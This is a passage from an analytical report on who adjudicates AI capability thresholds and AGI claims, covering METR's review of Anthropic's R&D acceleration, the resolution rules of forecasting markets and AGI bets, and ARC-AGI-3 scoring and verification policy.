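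A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's main estimate came from Anthropic's version of ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the team also relied on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

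Even a factor of exactly 2 on METR's measure would not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR compared recent progress with one earlier period, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October 2026, which would easily satisfy the condition about its cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

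Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power for training, so algorithms might have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labor, so labor would have to increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. The inputs are rough guesses, but the calculation shows why an adjudicator should not treat employees' sense of their own speed as a measure of progress.

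### What an outside reader changed

Without METR's review, readers of the August report would have seen its confident conclusion that the capability level had not yet been reached, but would not have learned that Anthropic privately considered the opposite plausible.

An earlier METR review had influenced the text of an Anthropic report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR based the updated review on changes that it expected Anthropic to make, in substance, in the public report.

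It is harder to tell whether METR changed the November ruling. Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days, and METR published in between. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work, so it presumably knew the findings before November 5, which means they could have influenced the first filing too. But Anthropic cited its expectations about future models, while METR had assessed progress up to October. Lawyers preparing the prospectus may also have pressed for disclosure, and the timing fits all these explanations.

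Outside review also depends on the developer's terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. But if a developer used such a veto, the public might never find out that a critical review existed.

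### Arguments for self-certification

Developers often know more about their systems than anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The company's estimate was closer to METR's eventual finding than the outside forecast was.

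Developers can also rule quickly. OpenAI announced its first conclusion about Astra the morning after reaching it, based on a few days of results. METR's work with Anthropic took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, though METR was studying a harder question and had to negotiate what it could publish. Still, a model that can attack well-protected computer systems may need stronger safeguards within days, and an adjudicator that took that long would be too slow to order them.

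Developers can also test models that outsiders have never seen. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that argument. A judge with access only to public models could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

These advantages support letting a developer rule first, particularly when the ruling adds safeguards, but they are weaker reasons for making its ruling final. An outside judge with enough access could learn much of what the developer knows, as METR did, and could review a quick decision after the safeguards were in place.

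### Arguments against self-certification

One objection is that the developer has an interest in the answer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as central to its business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic is therefore promising investors the same acceleration that could breach a safety threshold. It has reasons both to exaggerate the acceleration and to play it down, so outsiders can't assume a bias in one direction and correct for it. The same interest affects what evidence is disclosed. McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's assessment as protecting commercially sensitive details, but acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

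Developers can also change their definitions. Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced that it was applying the standard. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic had to protect against fewer kinds of thief. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees who might steal one. Anthropic may well be right, but it was relaxing a standard that it had to meet itself.

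Anthropic also changed the research threshold in April and again on July 8, 2026, a week before the date of the models that METR assessed. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. This makes the threshold harder to reach, but it didn't settle the dispute with METR, which had found that the overall pace was increasing. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It publishes its revisions with dates and reasons, so readers can see that the standard changed, which they couldn't do with the secret definition in the Microsoft contract.

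Developers can also change what a ruling requires of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the 2026 policy, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. When Anthropic later ruled that it had met the research threshold, its duty to stop was much weaker than it would have been under the earlier policy.

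Finally, outsiders cannot appeal a developer's ruling. METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it had no way to make the company reconsider. The trust could have commissioned a review of the August report, but even if the review had been critical, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still have made the decision.

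## Writing rules that outsiders can apply: forecasting platforms and wagers

Forecasting platforms have to settle questions about AI systems that their staff did not build and may never have used. They publish resolution criteria before anyone knows the answer, so that an outsider can check the criteria against the public record and work out who won. Polymarket and Kalshi users bet real money, Manifold users bet play money, and Metaculus users earn points for accurate forecasts.

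Some AGI questions on these platforms depend on whether a company has announced AGI, and others on whether a system can pass a list of tests. An announcement is easy to observe, but it may be false, and a company could build AGI and tell nobody. Tests are closer to what most people want to know, but somebody has to run them.

### Has a company announced AGI?

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces Polymarket's rule for this question. The answer is Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

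Kalshi has two such markets. Under its one-sentence rule for OpenAI, given in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the market resolves to Yes if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and OpenAI is the only source. The other market covers any company and has a much stricter rule, given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. The company must say outright that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. Kalshi can confirm the announcement from any of 21 sources, including the company itself, securities filings, Reuters and Axios.

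The table applies these rules to what Greg Brockman told reporters on September 3, 2026.

| Market | Phrase in the rule | Brockman's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | "OpenAI or an official representative" | Satisfied, since he is OpenAI's president and spoke at its briefing |
| Polymarket | "announces" | Doubtful, since he gave an opinion and left readers to decide |
| Polymarket | "that it has created" | Doubtful: "we're there" implies it, but "it might be about this model" is a guess |
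| Polymarket | "an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" | Doubtful: he used the term, but welcomed an "AGI era" instead of naming Astra as an AGI |
| Polymarket | "by December 31, 2026" | Satisfied |
| Polymarket | "a consensus of credible reporting" | Not satisfied, since the reports disagreed |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | "OpenAI announces" | Probably not satisfied, since he spoke "for me personally" |
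| Kalshi, OpenAI | "that they have attained AGI" | Close in meaning to "we're there" |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | "Outcome verified from OpenAI" | Not satisfied by press reports of a closed call |
| Kalshi, any company | "officially announces" | Not satisfied, since he avoided making a formal declaration when a reporter asked |
| Kalshi, any company | "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" | Not satisfied, since "we're there" uses none of these verbs |
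| Kalshi, any company | "after market issuance" | Satisfied only if Kalshi had opened the market by then |

No is the better answer in all three markets, but the case for it is weakest on Polymarket. Polymarket's rule accepts an announcement from an official representative and doesn't require it to be official or explicit. A trader who had bet on Yes could fairly argue that most people would call it an announcement when a company's president tells the press "we're there".

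The press coverage would not have settled the argument. Android Authority reported that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI", which contradicts Franzen's account of the company's position. Polymarket's rule has no provision for conflicting credible reports. ClearMarket, which grades how clearly such rules are written, gave this one a C partly for that reason.

Kalshi's stricter wording would also have been somewhat hard to apply. Fried wrote in Axios that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. "Reached" is one of Kalshi's four verbs, and Axios is one of its sources. But the company itself must make the statement, so a reporter's paraphrase of one man's belief shouldn't count. Jensen Huang's post that "AGI has arrived" was more explicit than anything Brockman said, but it fails too, because Huang did not claim that Nvidia had achieved AGI.

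Kalshi settled its 2024 and 2025 markets on OpenAI as No, according to Octagon AI. Another Kalshi market on AGI closed on October 1, 2026, four weeks after Brockman's call, but no public record of the result has turned up. No record has turned up either of anyone trying to settle the Polymarket question as Yes because of his remarks, and that question remains open until the end of December.

Before Astra, traders thought an announcement was unlikely. On June 3, 2026, the Polymarket price implied a 12% chance, though people had traded only about $78,000. Kalshi prices from that spring implied a 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030. For an announcement by any company before 2030, an undated market price implied a 71% chance. Many firms could meet that market's rule, including one with a weak product that needs publicity, because the rule requires only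 a verifiable company and coverage by at least two of the listed news organizations.

These prices are forecasts of what companies will say, which people inside the companies can know in advance. The Information reports that companies were rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information, at a time when bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Kalshi bars employees of the listed sources, and anyone else with important non-public information, from its any-company market. The listed sources include "company", so the ban seems to cover everyone who works for the developer making the announcement.

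### Can one system pass the tests?

Metaculus avoids the problem of announcements by listing tests. Its best-known AGI question dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when such a system would be built, tested and made public. The author is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus. A copy of the question text in Our World in Data (2023) describes the tasks as ones that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. One "unified" system must be able to do all four:

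1. Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset, or on a comparable dataset on which people score at least 90%.
3. Score at the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. The system may use only images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
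4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner contest offered a silver medal to a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. No program won it before the contest ended in 2019. Metaculus administrators noticed that past judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, so they interpreted the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the machine fail.

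In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that when they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations. The judges were students and paid online participants. The model passed a Turing test, but probably not the kind Metaculus means.

The **Winograd schema** criterion is met. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" means the trophy. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with passing. That seems slightly generous, because GPT-3 scored at most 89.7% on the original challenge and 77.7% on Winogrande in OpenAI's own paper. Later models have passed 90%.

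OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section, at about the 89th percentile, so the required score is no longer an obstacle. The limit on training data is still an obstacle, because data collected from much of the web almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams. Developers also don't publish their training data, so an outsider could not confirm that a model had stayed within the limit.

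**Montezuma's Revenge.** In February 2026, Mollick counted this as the only criterion left to meet. Specialized programs cleared the game's first level years ago, but they practiced for far more than 100 hours and could not hold a conversation. No developer has published a run by a general model under Metaculus's conditions, and developers have little commercial reason to try one. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might succeed, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps.

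Another problem with Mollick's count is that he credited three different models with one criterion each, while Metaculus requires one system to meet all four. In wording that Matuschak quotes, the system must not "simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" specialized in the individual tasks. A developer could satisfy the letter of this rule by fine-tuning one model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and the Atari game, though that model might not be able to do much else.

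### The harder Metaculus question

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It uses tasks that only "some humans" need to be able to complete, according to the copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. As in the first question, a single unified system must meet every criterion.

| Criterion | Position in December 2026 |
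|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to unmask the machine | No published pass |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions when given suitable robotic hardware | No published demonstration |
| Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Average met; errors in the test may put the 75% minimum out of reach |
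| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only the first answer | Unclear, since developers now rarely report APPS scores |

The MMLU criterion shows that an exact threshold can be misleading. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of a sample of MMLU's virology questions, including wrong answers in the key. A model that knew virology perfectly would lose marks wherever the key was wrong, and might score below 75% unless it had memorized the mistakes.

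In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the weakly general system in October 2027 and the general one in June 2033. The middle half of their estimates for the general system ran from October 2028 to June 2045. About two months earlier, they had expected the general system in July 2032. These forecasts all predate Astra.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that Metaculus forecasters once expected the weakly general system on October 18, 2025. By that day, models had become far more capable, but the forecast had slipped two years, to October 17, 2027. The forecasters may have been too optimistic, but they also had to predict whether anyone would test a model on an old Atari game under the right conditions, which has little to do with when a model becomes able to play it.

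Another set of Metaculus forecasts raises the same suspicion. Forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 32.8 months after the weakly general one. Counting from October 2027 gives July 2030, almost three years before they expected a "general" system. The comparison is rough, since different people answered each question and medians can't simply be added. Still, it would make little sense for superintelligence to arrive before general AI unless the Ferrari model or one of the old benchmarks was delaying the resolution of the general AI question.

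### Who settles the question

Metaculus staff normally settle its questions, and they also judge whether a Turing test was well designed. If people dispute whether a system meets the criteria, the question's rules call for a majority decision by its author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith. Evidence can be a demonstration or a "credible statement" by the developer, so developers could still play a part in certifying their own systems.

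Members of this small panel would not need to have money at stake, but they could have other interests. Aguirre also leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It is hard to tell whether he would prefer an early verdict, which might alarm the public, or a late one, which might suggest there was still time to act.

Manifold leaves the decision to whoever wrote the question. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its author will "feel comfortable calling it AGI" when Metaculus settles its own question. Another question, on weak AGI by the end of 2025, required agreement among "industry experts", and one trader rejected that standard, saying such experts are biased. Traders bet only play money, so a bad ruling does them little harm, but they are betting partly on the author's opinions.

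Kalshi settles its own markets by checking the listed sources. The exchange files its trading rules with its regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In a 2024 filing, Kalshi itself certified that a new rule complied with the law. The commission can act against an exchange that breaks its rules, but it doesn't decide whether a company has announced AGI. Kalshi earns trading fees whichever side wins, so it is a more disinterested judge than a developer, though it still has a reason to avoid a ruling that would drive away large customers.

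Polymarket hands the job to outsiders through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token rule on disputes. It works in four steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. Polymarket once let anyone do this, but for the AGI question it accepts proposals only from approved accounts.
2. For about two hours, anyone who disagrees can challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
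3. After a first challenge, someone makes a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders.
4. The token holders vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. They can answer Yes or No, or find that the proposal came too early.

UMA fines voters who vote with the minority, according to *Strange Judges*. The fine is meant to encourage accuracy, since honest voters should agree on the truth. But on an ambiguous question, the safest vote is the one that other large token holders are likely to cast. A voter deciding whether Brockman's "we're there" was an announcement would have to consider how those holders would read it, as well as what he meant.

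Past rulings are an uncertain guide to later ones. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of rulings, reports that voters consider the "spirit of the market", meaning what a reasonable trader would have understood at the start. In 2025 voters refused to rely on press reports of who had won an IndyCar race, even though the rule allowed them to. Under a similar rule, press reports were enough to settle a question about New York's Democratic primary for mayor.

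The archive also states that voters need a recording, not just journalists' summaries, to settle a question about what someone said at a press conference. That practice would favor No on Brockman's remarks, which the public knows through reporters' notes. But Polymarket's AGI rule explicitly allows credible reporting, so voters could have voted either way.

### Voters with bets of their own

Polymarket calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter" on its website. Barron's (2026) found that two of them had bet on No in a disputed market about Presidents Trump and Xi and then voted for No. Barron's also examined a random sample of 50 predictions that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and in every case that person's vote matched the bet.

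A vote that matches the voter's bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who believes the answer is No may both bet on No and vote for it. But in an ordinary arbitration, an arbitrator who had bet on the result would have to step down, whatever the reason for the bet.

The *Wall Street Journal* had also investigated the votes and could connect at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). The Defiant adds that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets, and that about one dispute in five had a voter with a stake in the result. Barron's found a much higher rate, 72%, in its sample. The two newspapers used different samples and may have matched wallets to bets differently, so the true rate is uncertain, but at either rate the voters do not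 fit the description of an impartial arbiter.

Defenders of UMA argue that voters have a financial reason to rule honestly, because a reputation for false rulings would lower the value of their tokens. This protection weakens when the bets are large compared with the value of the tokens. During a 2025 dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, all UMA tokens were worth $95 million, while people had traded $242 million on the question, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The trading total overstates the possible gain, since the same bet can change hands many times. About $78,000 had been traded on the AGI question by June 2026, so there was little to gain from buying votes on it.

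Polymarket also influences rulings, because it writes the rules that the token holders apply. In June 2026, voters ruled No in an $85 million dispute over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who claimed to have lost $500,000 and accused Polymarket of changing the rules and leaving voters no choice but to "ratify" the result. Another trader argued that the date of the sale should count, not the date the company disclosed it. A similar argument could arise over AGI if a developer announced in January that an internal model had reached it in December.

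In 2025 UMA voters ruled Yes on a question about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, although neither government had confirmed one. Polymarket admitted that the ruling came too soon but gave no refunds. A trader who lost a bet on AGI through a similar mistake would probably have little recourse because, as *Strange Judges* notes, Polymarket's terms disclaim responsibility for disputes over how a question is settled.

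### Bets between named people

People who bet against each other can agree in advance on how to choose the judges. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules, Kapor and Kurzweil each join a three-person committee or name someone to serve instead, and the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, chooses the third member. The committee picks three judges and three people to compete with the machine.

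Each judge interviews the machine and the three people online, spending two hours with each candidate. The machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Anyone can work out the result from the judges' votes and rankings.

The procedure has held up much better than Metaculus's list. It doesn't depend on a dataset or contest that could disappear, and a judge in 2029 can ask questions that nobody had thought of in 2002, so a developer can't train a model on the answers. Its weakness is that it measures how well a machine imitates a human. A machine that could solve any problem within seconds would have to hide this to pass, and a machine more capable than the judges could fail because it was bad at pretending to be human.

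Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage took the opposite approach in their bet on the end of 2027, which lists ten tasks and leaves the verdict to a panel of judges:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
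5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

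If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. To break even on money alone, Brundage would need a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%.

The tasks are much closer to what people mean by general intelligence than an SAT paper is, but several are hard to judge. "Pulitzer-caliber" doesn't require a Pulitzer Prize, so the panel must rely on taste. "Bug-free" is hard to verify because testers can show that a program has a bug far more easily than they can show it has none. Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win, so if the panel rejected the books and the screenplays, it would have to accept all the others.

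### Exact tests and room for judgment

Anyone can apply an exact criterion, but it locks in what its author thought was difficult at the time. Aguirre chose Winograd schemas and an Atari game in 2020, when both were serious challenges for AI. Six years later, the remaining obstacles are a contest that no longer exists, training data that nobody can inspect and a game that nobody has reason to run. A loose criterion such as "feel comfortable calling it AGI" cannot go out of date in this way, but traders have to guess the judge's opinion.

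Metaculus tried to soften its exact criteria with phrases such as "comparable data set" and "sufficiently similar". These let staff replace an obsolete test, but staff must then decide what is similar enough, perhaps when everyone already knows which system the decision would help. For example, whether GPT-4.5 passed depends heavily on how staff interpret the Loebner criterion.

A better rule would state what each test is meant to measure and who may replace it if it lapses. The replacement could be limited to systems released after the change. For the Loebner criterion, Metaculus could use the interview format from the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which specifies the number of judges, the length of each conversation and the pass mark but leaves the questions open. Someone would still have to pay the judges and persuade a developer to enter its model.

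## Testing a system and verifying its score: the ARC Prize Foundation

The ARC Prize Foundation writes its own tests and runs them on models from the major developers, whereas nobody has to run the AGI tests that Metaculus lists. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, founded the nonprofit in 2024. It counts a system as AGI if the system can learn every skill people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can".

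Under this definition, a system that knows a great deal is still not AGI if it needs huge amounts of practice to learn anything new. The foundation therefore designs its tests to measure learning and to make prior knowledge useless. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, and ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, are collections of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games.

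### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a system

In each game the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colors. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo command and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

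The designers left out words, numbers and recognizable objects such as keys, because a language model would already know what those mean. The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help. Luck doesn't help much either, because the designers decided that random moves should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The benchmark has 135 games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and does not use them for official scores. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55, which it guards more closely, for its annual competition.

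### How the foundation calculates a score

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives this formula for one level:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the human baseline for that level. As printed, the formula squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow a score of 132%. But the text of the report gives 115% as the maximum for a level, so the cap presumably applies after squaring. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, the scores would be:

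| Actions taken | Calculation | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (20/10)² = 4 | 115%, because of the cap |
| 20 | (20/20)² = 1 | 100% |
| 25 | (20/25)² = 0.64 | 64% |
| 40 | (20/40)² = 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | (20/100)² = 0.04 | 4% |

The foundation stops a run once the system has used five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, for a total of 15. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or 47%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

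The cap of 115% lets a strong result on one level make up for a weaker one on another, so a system can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level. For example, a system that scored 115% on each of the first four levels could take 23 actions on a final level with a baseline of 20 and still get 100% for the game.

The technical report calls measuring efficiency by actions alone an "opinionated decision." Measuring it by money would give a different result. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The people who set the baseline received about $14 a game for taking part, plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra can match people in the number of moves but costs far more per game, and the foundation's definition of AGI doesn't specify which kind of efficiency matters.

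### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public (486 according to the technical report) at a test center in San Francisco. Each person attended a 90-minute session and could attempt each game only once. Staff didn't mention ARC Prize or AI testing, and participants got the same information about the games as a model does.

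About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. On this basis, it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person can. Across the 25 public games, participants succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest.

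The foundation sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. People who gave up or ran out of time don't affect the baseline, so a score of 100% is well above what an average participant would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI was defending its own model's low score, but the estimate is plausible given how many attempts failed.

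The foundation first used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median after seeing that one lucky early choice could distort a level, and it raised the cap from 100% to 115% at the same time. The two changes increased scores by only about half a percentage point. Even so, anyone who ties a contract or bet to an ARC score should specify the version of the scoring rules, because the foundation can revise them.

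### The verification policy

Training on a benchmark's public tasks can inflate a score, and the technical report gives evidence that models had at least learned the format of the older puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 represents colors as numbers, such as 3 for green. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on it, the model used the right colors even though the prompt described neither the benchmark nor its color code.

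Hidden test sets are the foundation's main defense. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every developer it tests to sign a zero-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the tasks that pass through its servers. The foundation also compares scores on public and hidden tasks to look for signs of leakage, and plans to replace each benchmark after about a year. It admits that some leakage is possible. The policy doesn't mention inspecting the developers' servers, so the foundation relies on the developers to keep their promise.

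The other main rules are:

- **Which models qualify.** The foundation chooses which models to test. It normally wants public models from trusted sources, and a commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a model with many paying customers has to be good at more than one benchmark.
- **Cost.** No run on the semi-private tasks may cost more than $10,000. The foundation uses a single run and doesn't average several.
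- **Timing.** It publishes a result within 30 days of the test, or within 30 days of release if the model wasn't yet public. A sponsor can't extend the deadline.
- **Personal interests.** Board members and staff must disclose shares in a lab, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs there. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results.
- **Donations.** The foundation accepts money and computing credits from AI labs and names its donors. They get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over methods.
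- **Outside oversight.** Three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the policy and methods. They do not check every individual result.

The timing rule has a gap that matters for rulings on AGI. The 30 days never begin if the foundation tests an internal model that the developer never releases.

The foundation has not followed all of these rules. Astra's score of 62.7% came from a run that cost $26,098, more than two and a half times the limit. The eight Astra runs at medium reasoning effort or above each cost between $17,332 and $48,090. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still had a note saying that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run.

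The breach doesn't make Astra's score wrong, and the foundation published the cost of each run. The limit is probably left over from the older puzzles, since the technical report had already put the cost of fully testing a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3 at tens of thousands of dollars. But an unenforced limit lets the foundation choose which expensive models to test. A developer that it turned away because of cost could fairly complain that OpenAI got an exception.

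The policy also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, which conflicts with the evidence. The technical report calls the public games "materially easier", and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Which set is harder matters because the foundation looks for unexpected gaps between scores on the two sets when it decides whether to accept a submission.

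The outside panel now has three members, all respected academics. It had four when ARC Prize announced its verification program, and the foundation expected to add more. The foundation also promised that the panel would "audit and validate" the methods, while the current policy describes "a high-level review". The panel can catch a flawed method through such a review, but it might not notice an error in a particular model's score.

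### Ties to the companies it tests

Five AI labs sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, so the foundation depends partly on companies whose models it scores. It has also been friendly with OpenAI. On December 20, 2024, the foundation presented the results of the reasoning model o3 alongside Sam Altman at an OpenAI launch event, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In the same post, the foundation said it looked forward to working with OpenAI on future benchmarks.

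The foundation did report the conditions of the o3 test. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), gave o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 as 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed.

The ARC Prize Foundation was similarly careful in 2025, after OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini returned answers to only 29 of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but got 89% of those right. The foundation warned readers not to report the 89% figure, because the puzzles o4-mini answered were not a representative sample. If the foundation had counted the missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 26%.

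A sponsor had much more access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, and Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced o3 and its FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld a separate set of problems from OpenAI.

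Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose its arrangement with Epoch AI and whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material (Meyer, 2025). Nobody has shown that OpenAI did so. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the released version. The two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing and selections of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating.

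Both organizations took money from companies they test, but a donor to ARC Prize should never see the hidden tasks outside a test, and the public can find out who the donors are. An outsider therefore has fewer reasons to doubt an ARC score than the original o3 score on FrontierMath.

### The harness dispute

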